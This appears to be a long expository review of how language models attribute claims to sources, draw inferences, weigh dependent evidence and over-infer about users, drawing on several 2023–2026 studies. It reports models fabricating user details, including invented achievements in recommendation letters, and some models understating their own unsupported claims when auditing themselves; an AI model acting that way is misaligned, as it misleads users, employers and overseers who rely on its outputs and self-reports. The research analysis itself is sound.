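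Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, divide the failures into two kinds. An answer is extrapolatory if its source has too little information to confirm it, and contradictory if its source conflicts with it. In an extrapolatory example, a search engine gave the highest price of a gallon of petrol in the United States as $6.34, in California, but the article it cited gave a national average of $4.865 and reported that prices had passed $5 in ten states. In a contradictory example, the answer put German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31%, although its source gave 3.81%.

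*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses four labels: supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant. Partial support means that some of the facts needed for the answer are missing. For example, an answer states that Heath Ledger played Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited passage only lists him among the film's stars. Hu and colleagues treat "extrapolatory" as equivalent to "irrelevant", which is doubtful because a proxy source misleads people by being on the right subject. The petrol article, for instance, is about American petrol prices.

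*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) labels the steps of an argument, but its labels can also be applied to claims and their sources. The label "implied" falls between "entailment" and "neutral". It describes a conclusion that is a natural next step from the premises but needs a linking premise they don't contain.

The table applies each scheme to the claim that the company sold the mill 40,000 tonnes of wheat in March.

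| Source | "According to" test | Three labels | Four labels with partial support | Scheme with "implied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract for this sale | Attributable | Attributable | Supportive | Entailment |
| News report of the sale that omits the quantity | Not attributable | Extrapolatory | Partially supportive | Neutral |
| Bill of lading for 40,000 tonnes in March | Not attributable | Extrapolatory | Partially supportive | Implied |
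| Trade agreement | Not attributable | Extrapolatory | Irrelevant | Neutral |
| Company's statement that it sold the mill nothing in March | Not attributable | Contradictory | Contradictory | Contradiction |

Some of these labels are debatable. For instance, someone might call the trade agreement partially supportive because it makes the sale slightly more likely.

The bill of lading and the trade agreement receive the same label in the first two schemes, even though the bill raised the probability of the sale from 5% to 96.3% in the earlier illustrative figures and the agreement raised it only to 7.3%. The label "partially supportive" separates them, but it also covers the news report, which leaves the quantity entirely open. The label shows that a needed fact is missing, but not how easily a reader could guess it. The label "implied" comes closest to what someone weighing the evidence wants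 to know, although it too covers a wide range of probabilities.

### Strict and permissive standards

Under a strict standard, an answer may report only what its sources state or entail. A permissive standard also allows one-step inferences that most readers would make without noticing.

The best argument for strictness is that it lets readers check an answer without guessing which linking premise the model used. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises a related concern that language researchers usually do not use "entailment" in the strict logical sense, and sometimes count whatever people would ordinarily take to follow. The paper calls this "entailment by democracy" and accepts it for studying everyday language, but objects that it provides no standard for deciding whether an inference is correct, which may affect models trained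 on such data.

The "according to" test is open to the same objection. It relies on an ordinary hearer's judgement, in practice the majority view of five annotators, although Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to apply it strictly and assume nothing beyond the text. Even their own examples require some inference. In one, the reader has to work out Harrison's age in November 1968 from his date of birth. Another gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the question is whether the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

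Two of the researchers also labelled 50 examples from each of two tasks. Although the rule was explicitly strict, the trained annotators tended to be more lenient than the researchers. Several disagreements were over names. In one, the question and answer were about a charity founded by John Mayer, but the source's sentence about its founding called him only "mayer". The annotators accepted that this was the same man, and the researchers did not. On that task, annotators agreed with one another at 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement with the researchers was only 0.54.

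The hardest case for a strict standard is good evidence that falls short of entailment, such as the mill's delivery log and the matching bank record. Together, the two records don't entail the sale, because the payment could have been for something else. But if the model drew no conclusion from them, its answer would leave out the most useful thing it had learned.

A strict standard also favours copying. Rashkin and colleagues tested a program that summarised news articles by copying sentences from them. Of its understandable summaries, 99.4% were attributable to the articles, compared with 54.1% of the understandable highlights written by the journalists. Some of the journalists' failures may be real errors, but few people would conclude from these scores that the program wrote better summaries.

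The argument for a permissive standard is that people cannot communicate without leaving things for others to infer. The example judgements in *Hey, guess what* (2026) show how narrow strict entailment is. If Mary invites Linda to her party, it follows that Mary is having a party, but not that Linda accepts. If Mary makes a reservation, it follows that she provides a time, but not that she plans to go. Most people would still assume she plans to go, and an answer that included this assumption would seldom mislead anyone.

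A permissive standard needs a limit, and another question in the same work suggests one: is death or the apocalypse the only way to imagine the second statement being false? For example, if someone falls asleep, only an event like that would keep them from later waking up. An inference is safe enough to leave unstated if only a freak event could make it false. By that test, the bill of lading doesn't establish the sale, because a company might send its own grain to a mill and pay a fee to have it ground, which is ordinary business.

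The copper headline is the hardest case for the permissive side. Marcel hoped that the talks would cover copper, had precedents to point to and struck the interviewer as optimistic. Concluding that he expected an exemption is a small step that many careful people would take without noticing. But the difference between hoping and expecting matters to someone trading copper. The risk of error also grows when a research agent uses each conclusion as a source for the next. If each of five steps is 90% likely to be right when the earlier ones are, the probability that all five are right is about 59%.

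*Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) argues that everyday reasoning needs both a laxer and a stricter standard of proof. The two standards can give different results when some of the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a contract supports the wheat sale, but one letter suggests that the mill later cancelled and an equally good letter suggests that it didn't. Under the laxer standard, which the paper compares to proof in civil cases, nobody has shown that the mill cancelled, so the contract is enough to establish the sale. Under the stricter standard, which it compares to proof beyond reasonable doubt, the uncertainty about the cancellation carries over to the sale, which remains unproved.

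How strict the standard for an inference should be depends on how people will use the answer. A trader deciding which firm to call can act on a looser standard than a journalist about to print that a sale took place. It is often unclear from the prompt which of them is asking, so the model should distinguish what the sources state from what it has inferred. Readers can then accept or reject the inference themselves.

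### How US intelligence analysts separate information from judgement

American intelligence agencies have a written rule on where a permissible inference ends. National Intelligence University traces it to the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which did not explain its language about confidence and was followed by a search that failed to find the weapons. In 2004, Congress required evaluators to check whether analysts expressed uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, turned that requirement into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. ODNI replaced that directive with *Analytic Standards* (2015), which it has since amended.

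The directive requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts must state an assumption explicitly if the argument hinges on it or if it serves as a linking premise across an important gap in the information. They must also explain the consequences if the assumption is wrong, and assess plausible alternative explanations.

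For likelihood, analysts have to choose from a fixed list of terms.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

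The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgement, which includes the quantity and quality of the sources. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 13.6% estimate for the wheat sale because the prior was a guess. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

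A wheat answer written this way might read:

> The two countries have an agreement that lowers the duty on wheat, and the exporting country published its total wheat exports for March. None of the sources we found names the company or the mill. Assuming that this company sells to this mill about as often as similar firms do, the sale is very unlikely to have taken place. We have low confidence in this estimate because we have no information about earlier dealings between the two firms. A contract or an invoice would change this estimate.

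A reader who disagrees with this answer can see which assumption to dispute. If the company is the mill's main supplier, that assumption is wrong and the estimate should be much higher.

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that the directive rests on assumptions, including that analysts can apply its standards consistently and that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning. The wheat case gives some reason to doubt the first assumption. The same two sources give a probability of sale of 1.5%, 13.6% or 81.8%, depending on which of the three reference classes considered earlier is used. Three analysts could therefore write "almost no chance", "very unlikely" and "very likely", each using the correct term for their own number. The list makes the terms precise but can't supply a missing prior, so stating assumptions explicitly matters more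 than the likelihood terms.

### Why "may have" does not rescue a claim

A cautious model might instead write that the company "may have" sold the mill 40,000 tonnes in March, and still cite the trade agreement. "May have" is not on the directive's list, and it fits almost any probability above zero. It is equally true that the company may have sold 50,000 tonnes, or that a competitor may have supplied the mill. Readers will still assume there was some reason to name this company and this amount, when both came from the question.

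A hedge makes a claim sound less certain but doesn't add any support for it. The "according to" test shows this. "According to the trade agreement, the company may have sold the mill 40,000 tonnes" misreports the agreement, which mentions neither firm, so the citation is as misleading as it would be with "sold."

If a source has a likelihood ratio of 1, an honest hedge expresses only the prior, so citing the source adds nothing. The real trade agreement, with a ratio of 1.5, is slightly better evidence, but "may have" doesn't tell the reader that the sale is still very unlikely.

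Sometimes "may have" or "could have" conveys a finding. If readers believed that an embargo had stopped all wheat trade between the two countries, an agreement permitting the trade would show them that the company could legally have sold the wheat. The answer should then state that the sale would have been legal, because the source establishes this.

Vague hedges are tempting because they are hard to prove wrong. Only evidence that ruled out the sale could contradict "the company may have sold the wheat". ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and a model that hedges every sentence avoids such judgements. If the model has found nothing that bears on the sale, it can state that it found no record of it and list where it looked. Readers need that list to judge how strongly the missing record suggests that the sale didn't happen.

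## Inferring particulars from general patterns, and causes from signs

The sources in the wheat example describe trade between two countries in general, but the answer describes a single sale, so the model has to infer something about one member of a class from facts about the whole class. A related step is inferring a cause from a sign, as when someone reads that wheat exports rose and concludes that a lower duty raised them. Researchers have measured how often language models make both kinds of inference without enough evidence, mostly with questions about people's lives rather than about trade.

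### From a class to one of its members

The first step usually has this form:

1. Most Fs are G.
2. This is an F.
3. So this is probably G.

If 90% of a mill's suppliers deliver by rail, and a company is one of those suppliers, it probably delivers by rail. This inference is good as long as the conclusion keeps the "probably" and the reader knows nothing that would put the company in a more informative reference class. The wheat answer omits the "probably", and its first premise is also false, because most pairs of company and mill made no such sale.

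People often say that birds fly, or that exporters use the lower duty, without specifying "all", "most" or "some". Linguists call such sentences generics. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that the truth of a generic doesn't depend on whether it holds for most of the class. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only some ducks do, and "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most Canadians are. Someone who knows only that a generic is true therefore can't tell how likely it is to hold for a particular member of the class.

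Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave 28 models, released in 2023 and 2024, matched versions of the same question. One version asks whether we can reasonably infer from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" that Chuck is cute, and the right answer is yes. Another asks whether this conclusion *deductively follows*. It doesn't, because Chuck may be an exception. On this simplest pattern, the models averaged 80.5% correct on the first version but only 25.1% on the second, so they accepted a reasonable inference as a deduction about three times in four. Models that did better on the first version tended to do worse on the second. Some may say "yes" whatever the question, but that would also mean they don't distinguish reasonable inferences from deductions.

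The same models usually let direct evidence about an individual override a generalisation. When the premises were that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety doesn't fly, 87% of the time they correctly refused to conclude that Tweety flies. The wheat question is harder because the model has only the generalisation to go on.

People make the same mistake. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) describes research in which people often accept "all Fs are G" when only the generic "Fs are G" is true. It also connects generics with stereotypes, which apply a generalisation about a social group to its individual members.

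### How much models make up about a user

An assistant that remembers its users has many opportunities to infer particulars about them from general patterns. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes between memories, which are facts an assistant extracts from what a user has said, and inferences, which are further attributes it concludes from those facts. For example, if a user mentions a job and a hobby, those are memories, while anything the assistant concludes from them about the user's home or love life is an inference.

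*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces MirageBench, a benchmark that measures how far such inferences go beyond the facts. It has 150 personas, which are invented users with 15 attributes each, such as occupation, diet and living situation. The assistant learns only three facts about each persona, in the persona's own words. One persona, Alex Chen, mentions working as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, going rock climbing last weekend, and having a cat called Pixel that knocked over a coffee.

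Twelve models then did six writing tasks for each persona. They wrote a dating profile, a weekend itinerary and a letter of recommendation, chose a birthday gift, described the user's home, and guessed what stressed the user most. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, split the responses into 143,616 claims about the users and gave each one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the paper | Mean share of claims |
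|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | The user enjoys rock climbing (the user called a climbing trip amazing) | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | The user might be a night owl (the user was watching anime at 4am) | about 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | The user's apartment has a modern design (the user is a software engineer) | 10.5% |
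| Fabricated | Has no support in the three facts | The user wants to meet someone adventurous (the user climbs and has a cat) | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues add the last two labels together and call the total over-inference. It averaged 41.6% of claims across the models, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Users never communicated roughly three-quarters of what the models wrote about them, a finding Sun and colleagues emphasize. That figure includes the third of all claims that the judge rated reasonable, so the 41.6% is closer to the rate of unsupported conclusions.

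Some inferences labeled "reasonable" have weak support. One late night isn't enough to show that someone is a night owl, and the claim counts as reasonable mainly because it includes the word "might".

To check the judge, one person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed on 89.8% of these claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.863 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the simpler question of whether a claim was over-inference, they agreed on 95%. When they disagreed on that question, the judge was usually more lenient. The person rejected 14 of the 100 claims in the sample that the judge had labelled reasonable, and accepted 6 of the 100 that it had labelled stereotypes. If those rates held for all the claims, the average would rise from 41.6% to about 45%. There was only one human annotator, so it is unknown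 how closely a second would have agreed with the first.

The personas come in three groups of 50. One group fits stereotypes about the person's job or background, one defies them, and one is neutral. Derek Park, who defies them, is a kindergarten teacher who mentions knitting a scarf and deadlifting 500 pounds. Over-inference was 44.8% for the personas who fit stereotypes, 43.9% for the neutral ones and 37.0% for those who defy stereotypes. Every model over-inferred more for personas who fit stereotypes than for those who defy them.

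The models never saw the full profiles, so the three facts presumably made the difference. When a teacher has just mentioned a 500-pound deadlift, it is hard to guess the rest from what people expect of teachers. Claims labeled as stereotypes account for 5.1 of the gap's 7.8 percentage points. The judge did see the profiles but was told to use them only for a separate accuracy check. If they influenced its labels anyway, they should have narrowed the gap, because a stereotyped claim about someone like Derek is more likely to be false.

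### Whether the tasks ask for invention

Asking a model to describe a home it knows nothing about means asking it to make something up. The prompt begins "Describe what you think", and the general instructions tell the model to be specific and personalized. A user who asks for this wants a guess and knows the answer is one. The labels don't account for that, and they mostly don't account for hedging either. Sun and colleagues cite a sentence saying the user's apartment "probably" has a modern design as an example of stereotyping.

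If the tasks were the whole explanation, over-inference should nearly disappear where a task needs no invention.

| Task | Over-inference | Stereotype | Fabricated | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the home | 57.8% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| Main source of stress | 39.8% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
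| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
| Dating profile | 28.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Birthday gift | 27.0% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 32.9% | 40.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives the top of this range as 59%, but its detailed results give 57.8%.)

The share of claims without proper support clearly depends on the task, and is more than twice as high for the home as for the gift. But even choosing a gift, which requires no invention, led to unsupported claims. A model can suggest a chalk bag because the user mentioned climbing, yet 27% of the claims in that task still lacked proper support. Excluding the home and the letter, the two tasks that most encourage invention, the rate over the remaining 85,493 claims is 33.9%.

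Some of what remains comes from the scoring rules. The judge had to treat the user's request as background, not evidence, so for the itinerary task it labelled "The user is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated. Sun and colleagues defend this by arguing that an assistant can't know what its user intends. That argument is hard to accept when the user has just asked for an itinerary. They concede that the rates are upper bounds for tasks that presuppose a lot about the user.

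The letter of recommendation differs from the home because a letter has to mention achievements. The models supplied them, for instance by claiming that the user had mentored junior colleagues. The user asked for a convincing letter, but the employer who reads it will take those claims as fact. A model could have left gaps for the user to fill in. The research agents that Yu and colleagues studied similarly filled gaps in their reports from memory.

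In another part of the benchmark, Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts and to mark each item as stated or inferred. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. So the models can mostly stay close to the evidence when that is the task, but they go beyond it when they are using the evidence to produce something else.

Sun and colleagues propose three mechanisms for this:

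- Longer answers draw more claims from the same three facts. Length correlated with over-inference at 0.59 in the models' audits of their own answers.
- Models fill gaps with what they learned in training about groups, such as software engineers.
- Some genres oblige a writer to assert things, whether or not there is evidence for them.

They did not test these mechanisms by changing one factor at a time. Length can't be the main reason why models differ, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek v4 Pro made almost the same number of claims, but their over-inference rates are ten points apart. The task results fit the other two mechanisms better. Descriptions of the home contain the most stereotypes, as one would expect if models fall back on the user's occupation. The letters contain few stereotypes and the most outright fabrication.

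A long-standing user also provides far more than three facts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about real users, who donated their chat histories. A model judge classified 77% of the memories as stated by the user, directly or in other words, 14% as following logically, and 9% as having weak support or none. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, a memory the judge classified as weakly supported.

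The 9% is far below MirageBench's 41.6%, but the two figures measure different things. Storing a note about a user doesn't call for invention the way writing a letter does. The judge's evidence also included earlier memories, so an unsupported memory could have counted as support for a later one. On the other hand, some of the low ratings may be mistakes, because the judge didn't see users' uploaded files.

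### Whether models can audit themselves

After each task, Sun and colleagues had the model list the claims in its response and apply the same four labels. A model that did this reliably could remove its unsupported claims before anyone read them.

| Model | Over-inference according to the judge | According to the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 45.4% | 40.8% |
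| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 44.6% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 44.5% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.1% | 43.2% |

Models that reported less over-inference tended to over-infer more. The rank correlation between reported and actual over-inference is −0.60, where −1 would mean the two rankings are exactly reversed. Sun and colleagues call this the Self-Monitoring Inversion.

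With only 12 models, this result is fragile. The authors recalculated the correlation on many random resamples of the models, a method called the bootstrap, and got a 95% interval from −0.90 to +0.06. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no relationship, and the authors call the finding exploratory. The correlation also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, and is only −0.33 among the other ten models.

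It is safer not to choose between models by comparing their self-reported rates. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models label their own claims strictly while others call nearly everything reasonable, and that the strict ones may also write more carefully. The models also divided their answers into claims very differently. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 claims per response where the judge found 12, while Qwen3-8B listed about 10 where the judge found 14. Rates of 46% and 13% from such different lists are hard to compare, even if both models were equally honest.

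The audit is more useful for comparing responses from the same model. Sun and colleagues used the judge's ratings to split each model's responses into a half with more over-inference than usual for that model and a half with less. They then paired responses from the two halves and measured how often the model's own audit gave the higher rate to the one from the worse half. Guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6 Plus, and eight of the 12 models reached at least 0.75. An assistant could therefore use its audit to decide which of its responses need checking, though it would still miss many bad ones.

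A mistaken inference does more harm if the assistant keeps it. In a small pilot with two personas, Sun and colleagues had models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. The average number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's profiles grew from 18.5 to 125, and the model removed only 0.4% of them from one round to the next. It kept the entry "urban professional lifestyle" after one user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt had told the models not to delete entries unless a new message contradicted them, so the growth is unsurprising, but the researchers saw no model withdraw an inference because of a contradiction.

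### From a sign to its cause

A sign is an effect that more than one cause could have produced. Suppose wheat exports jumped in March, just after a lower duty took effect. The lower duty may have caused the jump, but so could a good harvest, a weak currency, or a large cargo that missed its February sailing. The trade agreement is evidence that the duty fell, but to conclude that this caused the jump, a reader also needs evidence that exports would have been lower otherwise.

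Often a model has no evidence that the supposed cause was present or that it produced the effect. If a record shows only that someone slept badly and a model answers that stress kept them awake, the model has added both the stress and the claim that it caused the bad sleep. The premise linking the record to the answer would have to be that people who sleep badly are under stress and that the stress keeps them awake, which is again a generalisation about a class.

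*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A language model scored news articles by how well each explained a change in a contract's price. One contract, on whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026, fell from 0.320 to 0.225 and later recovered. The model gave its top score, 0.75, to an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat.

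It often gave the same article as the "cause" for other Ethereum contracts, whichever way their prices had moved. Since the article fit a rise as well as a fall, it didn't explain either. Like a proxy source, the article was on the right subject but didn't support the claim, which here was about cause.

The method did better on a contract about a Bank of Japan rate rise. The top article, which appeared before the price rose from 0.690 to 0.844, reported that the bank would consider an increase. The article is a plausible cause of the price change, but its timing and subject don't prove that traders were reacting to it.

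### Explaining a student's bad day

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, tested how models infer causes on a larger scale. They used three datasets, StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, which combine phone and other device records of American college students' activity and sleep with the students' reports of their moods. They picked 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. They then asked three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano, to explain each day.

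Each model explained each day six times, once for each combination of three amounts of data and two prompts. The smallest amount included only activity, sleep and mood. The second added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the third also added wider context, such as location or class deadlines. The prompt was either open or included an instruction to stay within the evidence. This produced 14,922 explanations.

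A day one standard deviation below a student's average isn't very unusual. If the student's daily values followed a normal distribution, about one day in six would be at least that low. For many of these days, the best explanation may be ordinary day-to-day variation.

One record listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a student in a single day and flagged it as a day of poor sleep. An error in the data or its processing is a more likely explanation than anything in the student's life. GPT-5 nano described the value as anomalous, then suggested causes or mechanisms that the record didn't establish.

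A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. Three are about unsupported causes, three about missing data, three about excessive confidence, four about timing errors, and three about unsupported diagnoses or states of mind. The score is the share of the 16 questions answered "yes".

A score of 0.15 therefore means that the judge found, on average, 2.4 of the 16 kinds of overreach. It does not mean that 15% of explanations overreached or that 15% of their claims were false. The questions overlap, so one mistake can count more than once. For example, a single sentence that blames a student's low mood on stress could count as an unsupported cause, a speculative mechanism, overstated certainty and an unsupported state of mind.

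| Dataset | Mean score, open prompt | Mean score, evidence-only prompt | Open prompt, least data | Open prompt, most data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 0.168 | 0.098 | 0.170 | 0.168 |
| GLOBEM | 0.139 | 0.083 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| CollegeExperience | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.165 | 0.102 |

Unsupported causes were the largest component. With the open prompt, the judge answered "yes" to between 29.5% and 39.4% of the questions about causes, depending on the dataset, and to almost none of those about timing. The models usually described the day correctly and in order, then added a reason that the record didn't contain.

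More data did not reliably help. The averages in the table fall for two of the datasets, but the three models differed widely. GPT-5 nano's score with the open prompt was slightly higher with the most data than with the least in all three datasets. Llama's fell from 0.123 to 0.016 in GLOBEM and barely changed in StudentLife. Zhu and colleagues regard Llama as the more cautious model. That may be right, but a very small model given a long data record might also just list the numbers, and an answer that explains nothing scores zero, the best possible score.

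Zhu and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when the data are rich enough to suggest a story but too weak to establish it. They point to StudentLife, which had the highest open-prompt average and also included information about students' classes and deadlines. Given a deadline, a model can easily write "stressed about coursework" even if nothing shows that the student was stressed.

This is plausible, but the scores only partly support it. The three datasets scored almost the same with the least data, which included no deadlines. As the models received more context, StudentLife's score stayed level while the other two fell. Deadlines may have cancelled out the benefit of the extra data, but they didn't raise the score. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the conclusion is an inference from a pattern to a cause.

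### What the evidence-only prompt changed

The second prompt instructed the models to propose only causes they could trace to the data, acknowledge missing data, hedge when the evidence was weak, and separate observations from interpretations. It lowered the average scores by 37% to 42%. Nearly every question in the judge's rubric corresponds to one of these instructions, so any model that follows instructions should score somewhat lower.

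The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5 nano's scores fell by about 60% in every dataset (from 0.214 to 0.080 in StudentLife, for example). Qwen's fell by 6% to 18%. Llama's rose in a few conditions where they were already close to zero. In GLOBEM with the middle amount of data, for instance, they rose from 0.023 to 0.038.

Two responses to this prompt show the difference it can make. One student had hardly moved all day and slept for 11.65 hours. GPT-5 nano described this, compared it with the previous days and named no cause, so it scored 0. Another student had been similarly inactive and slept for 13.86 hours. Llama described the low activity and long sleep and wrote that the reason could not be determined conclusively, but still suggested interpretations. It scored 0.312.

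The open prompt, "Please explain what may have contributed to this anomalous day", asked for much of what the judge then counted as overreach. A model that replies with possible causes is following the instruction. Zhu and colleagues argue that hedging doesn't ground a claim, so "may suggest stress" still overreaches if the record contains no sign of stress. That is true of a single suggested cause, for the same reason that "may have sold" doesn't make the wheat answer supported. But a response could list stress, illness, a day off and a phone left at home, and add that the data can't distinguish between them. That would be a good answer, yet the judge could still mark it down under the rubric for naming causes that the evidence doesn't support.

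The request can't fully explain the models' overconfidence, though. Even the open prompt reminded them to avoid unwarranted certainty about causes, and the judge still answered "yes" to about a quarter of the questions about excessive confidence.

People also found the rubric hard to apply. Two of the authors independently scored 100 explanations and agreed on whether there was any overreach in only 75% of them. Their scores for each explanation differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the evidence-only prompt lowered the mean score in any dataset (0.052 to 0.070). Random disagreement largely averages out over thousands of explanations, so the reduction from the prompt is probably real. The absolute scores are less certain because they depend on how strict the judge is, and this check did not compare either person with the judge.

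## How models weigh the number, independence and reliability of sources

A search for the wheat sale might return ten news reports about the trade agreement that all repeat one government press release. Even if a model reads every report correctly, it can overestimate the evidence for the sale by counting the reports as ten independent sources.

In an extreme example from Wittgenstein, retold in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a man who doubts a story in his newspaper buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two different papers that relied on the same wire report would give him slightly more evidence, but less than two papers that had each investigated the story. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that the two-source rule in newsrooms counts independent sources, not publications.

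*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculates how much evidence partly dependent reports provide. Suppose three reports agree, and reports of their kind are right 65% of the time. The strength of their combined evidence depends on their correlation, meaning how much they tend to be right or wrong together. The last column of the table applies the results to a reader who initially gives the reported claim a 50% chance of being true.

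| Correlation between the reports | Value in independent reports | Probability after all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 65% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes about two-thirds of what the second and third reports would otherwise add.

Experiments give mixed results on how much repeated information sways language models. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models discounted exact repetitions heavily. But the models also gave a message more or less weight according to its stated origin, even when nothing in the text confirmed that origin. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that repeating the less credible source's information could reverse models' preferences between sources. Their remedy reduced this effect by up to 79.2%. The findings on repetition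 are compatible, because a discounted copy can still carry enough weight to change a close decision.

### Two groups with the same share of good reports

A related error is to mistake the amount of evidence for its strength. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested for this error in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, using three tasks adapted from psychology. They recruited 100 people for each task and ran each of nine models 100 times.

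In the community task, the reader sees 39 statements about animals from two groups. For example, a squirrel shares its winter nuts with an elderly turtle, and a skunk steals a berry from the market. The larger group has 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 and 4, so 69% of the deeds in each group are good. The reader then chooses which group a new teammate should come from.

The investment task has the same structure. One company has 16 positive and 8 negative statements, and the other has 8 positive and 4 negative. The reader chooses which stock to buy. In both tasks, Mai and colleagues treat an even split between the two options as the neutral result.

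The conspiracy task has two short stories. In one, your boss and the coworker beside you start emailing each other much more the day before you learn you've missed a promotion. In the other, the families of three construction company owners check into the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices drastically. The reader rates how connected the events are, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 labelled "uncertain".

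| Respondent | Chose the smaller group | Chose the company with fewer statements | Conspiracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama-8B-IT | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-IT | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
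| Llama-4-Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that most models infer patterns that aren't there, and do so more than people. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt narrowed the gap but didn't close it. On the community task, for instance, the gap fell from 31 percentage points to 20.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because the human figure counts different people with different tastes, whereas a model's 100 runs are repeated answers from the same model. A model that slightly prefers the larger group and acts on that preference every time will score close to zero, just as it would with a strong preference.

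### Is the larger group the wrong choice?

There is a good reason to have a slight preference. Laplace's rule estimates the probability that the next deed will be good as

(good deeds + 1) / (all deeds + 2),

which is the right estimate for someone who began by considering every rate of good behaviour equally likely. It gives 19/28, or 0.679, for the larger group and 10/15, or 0.667, for the smaller. In the investment task, it gives 0.654 and 0.643. The estimate for the better-documented option is also more certain. A careful chooser could therefore pick the larger group every time, and the study would score that as the strongest possible illusion.

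The even split isn't the right baseline for everyone else either. A reader who expected 80% of deeds to be good before reading anything should choose the smaller group, because its shorter record lowers that expectation less. The statements alone don't make the two options equal in either case.

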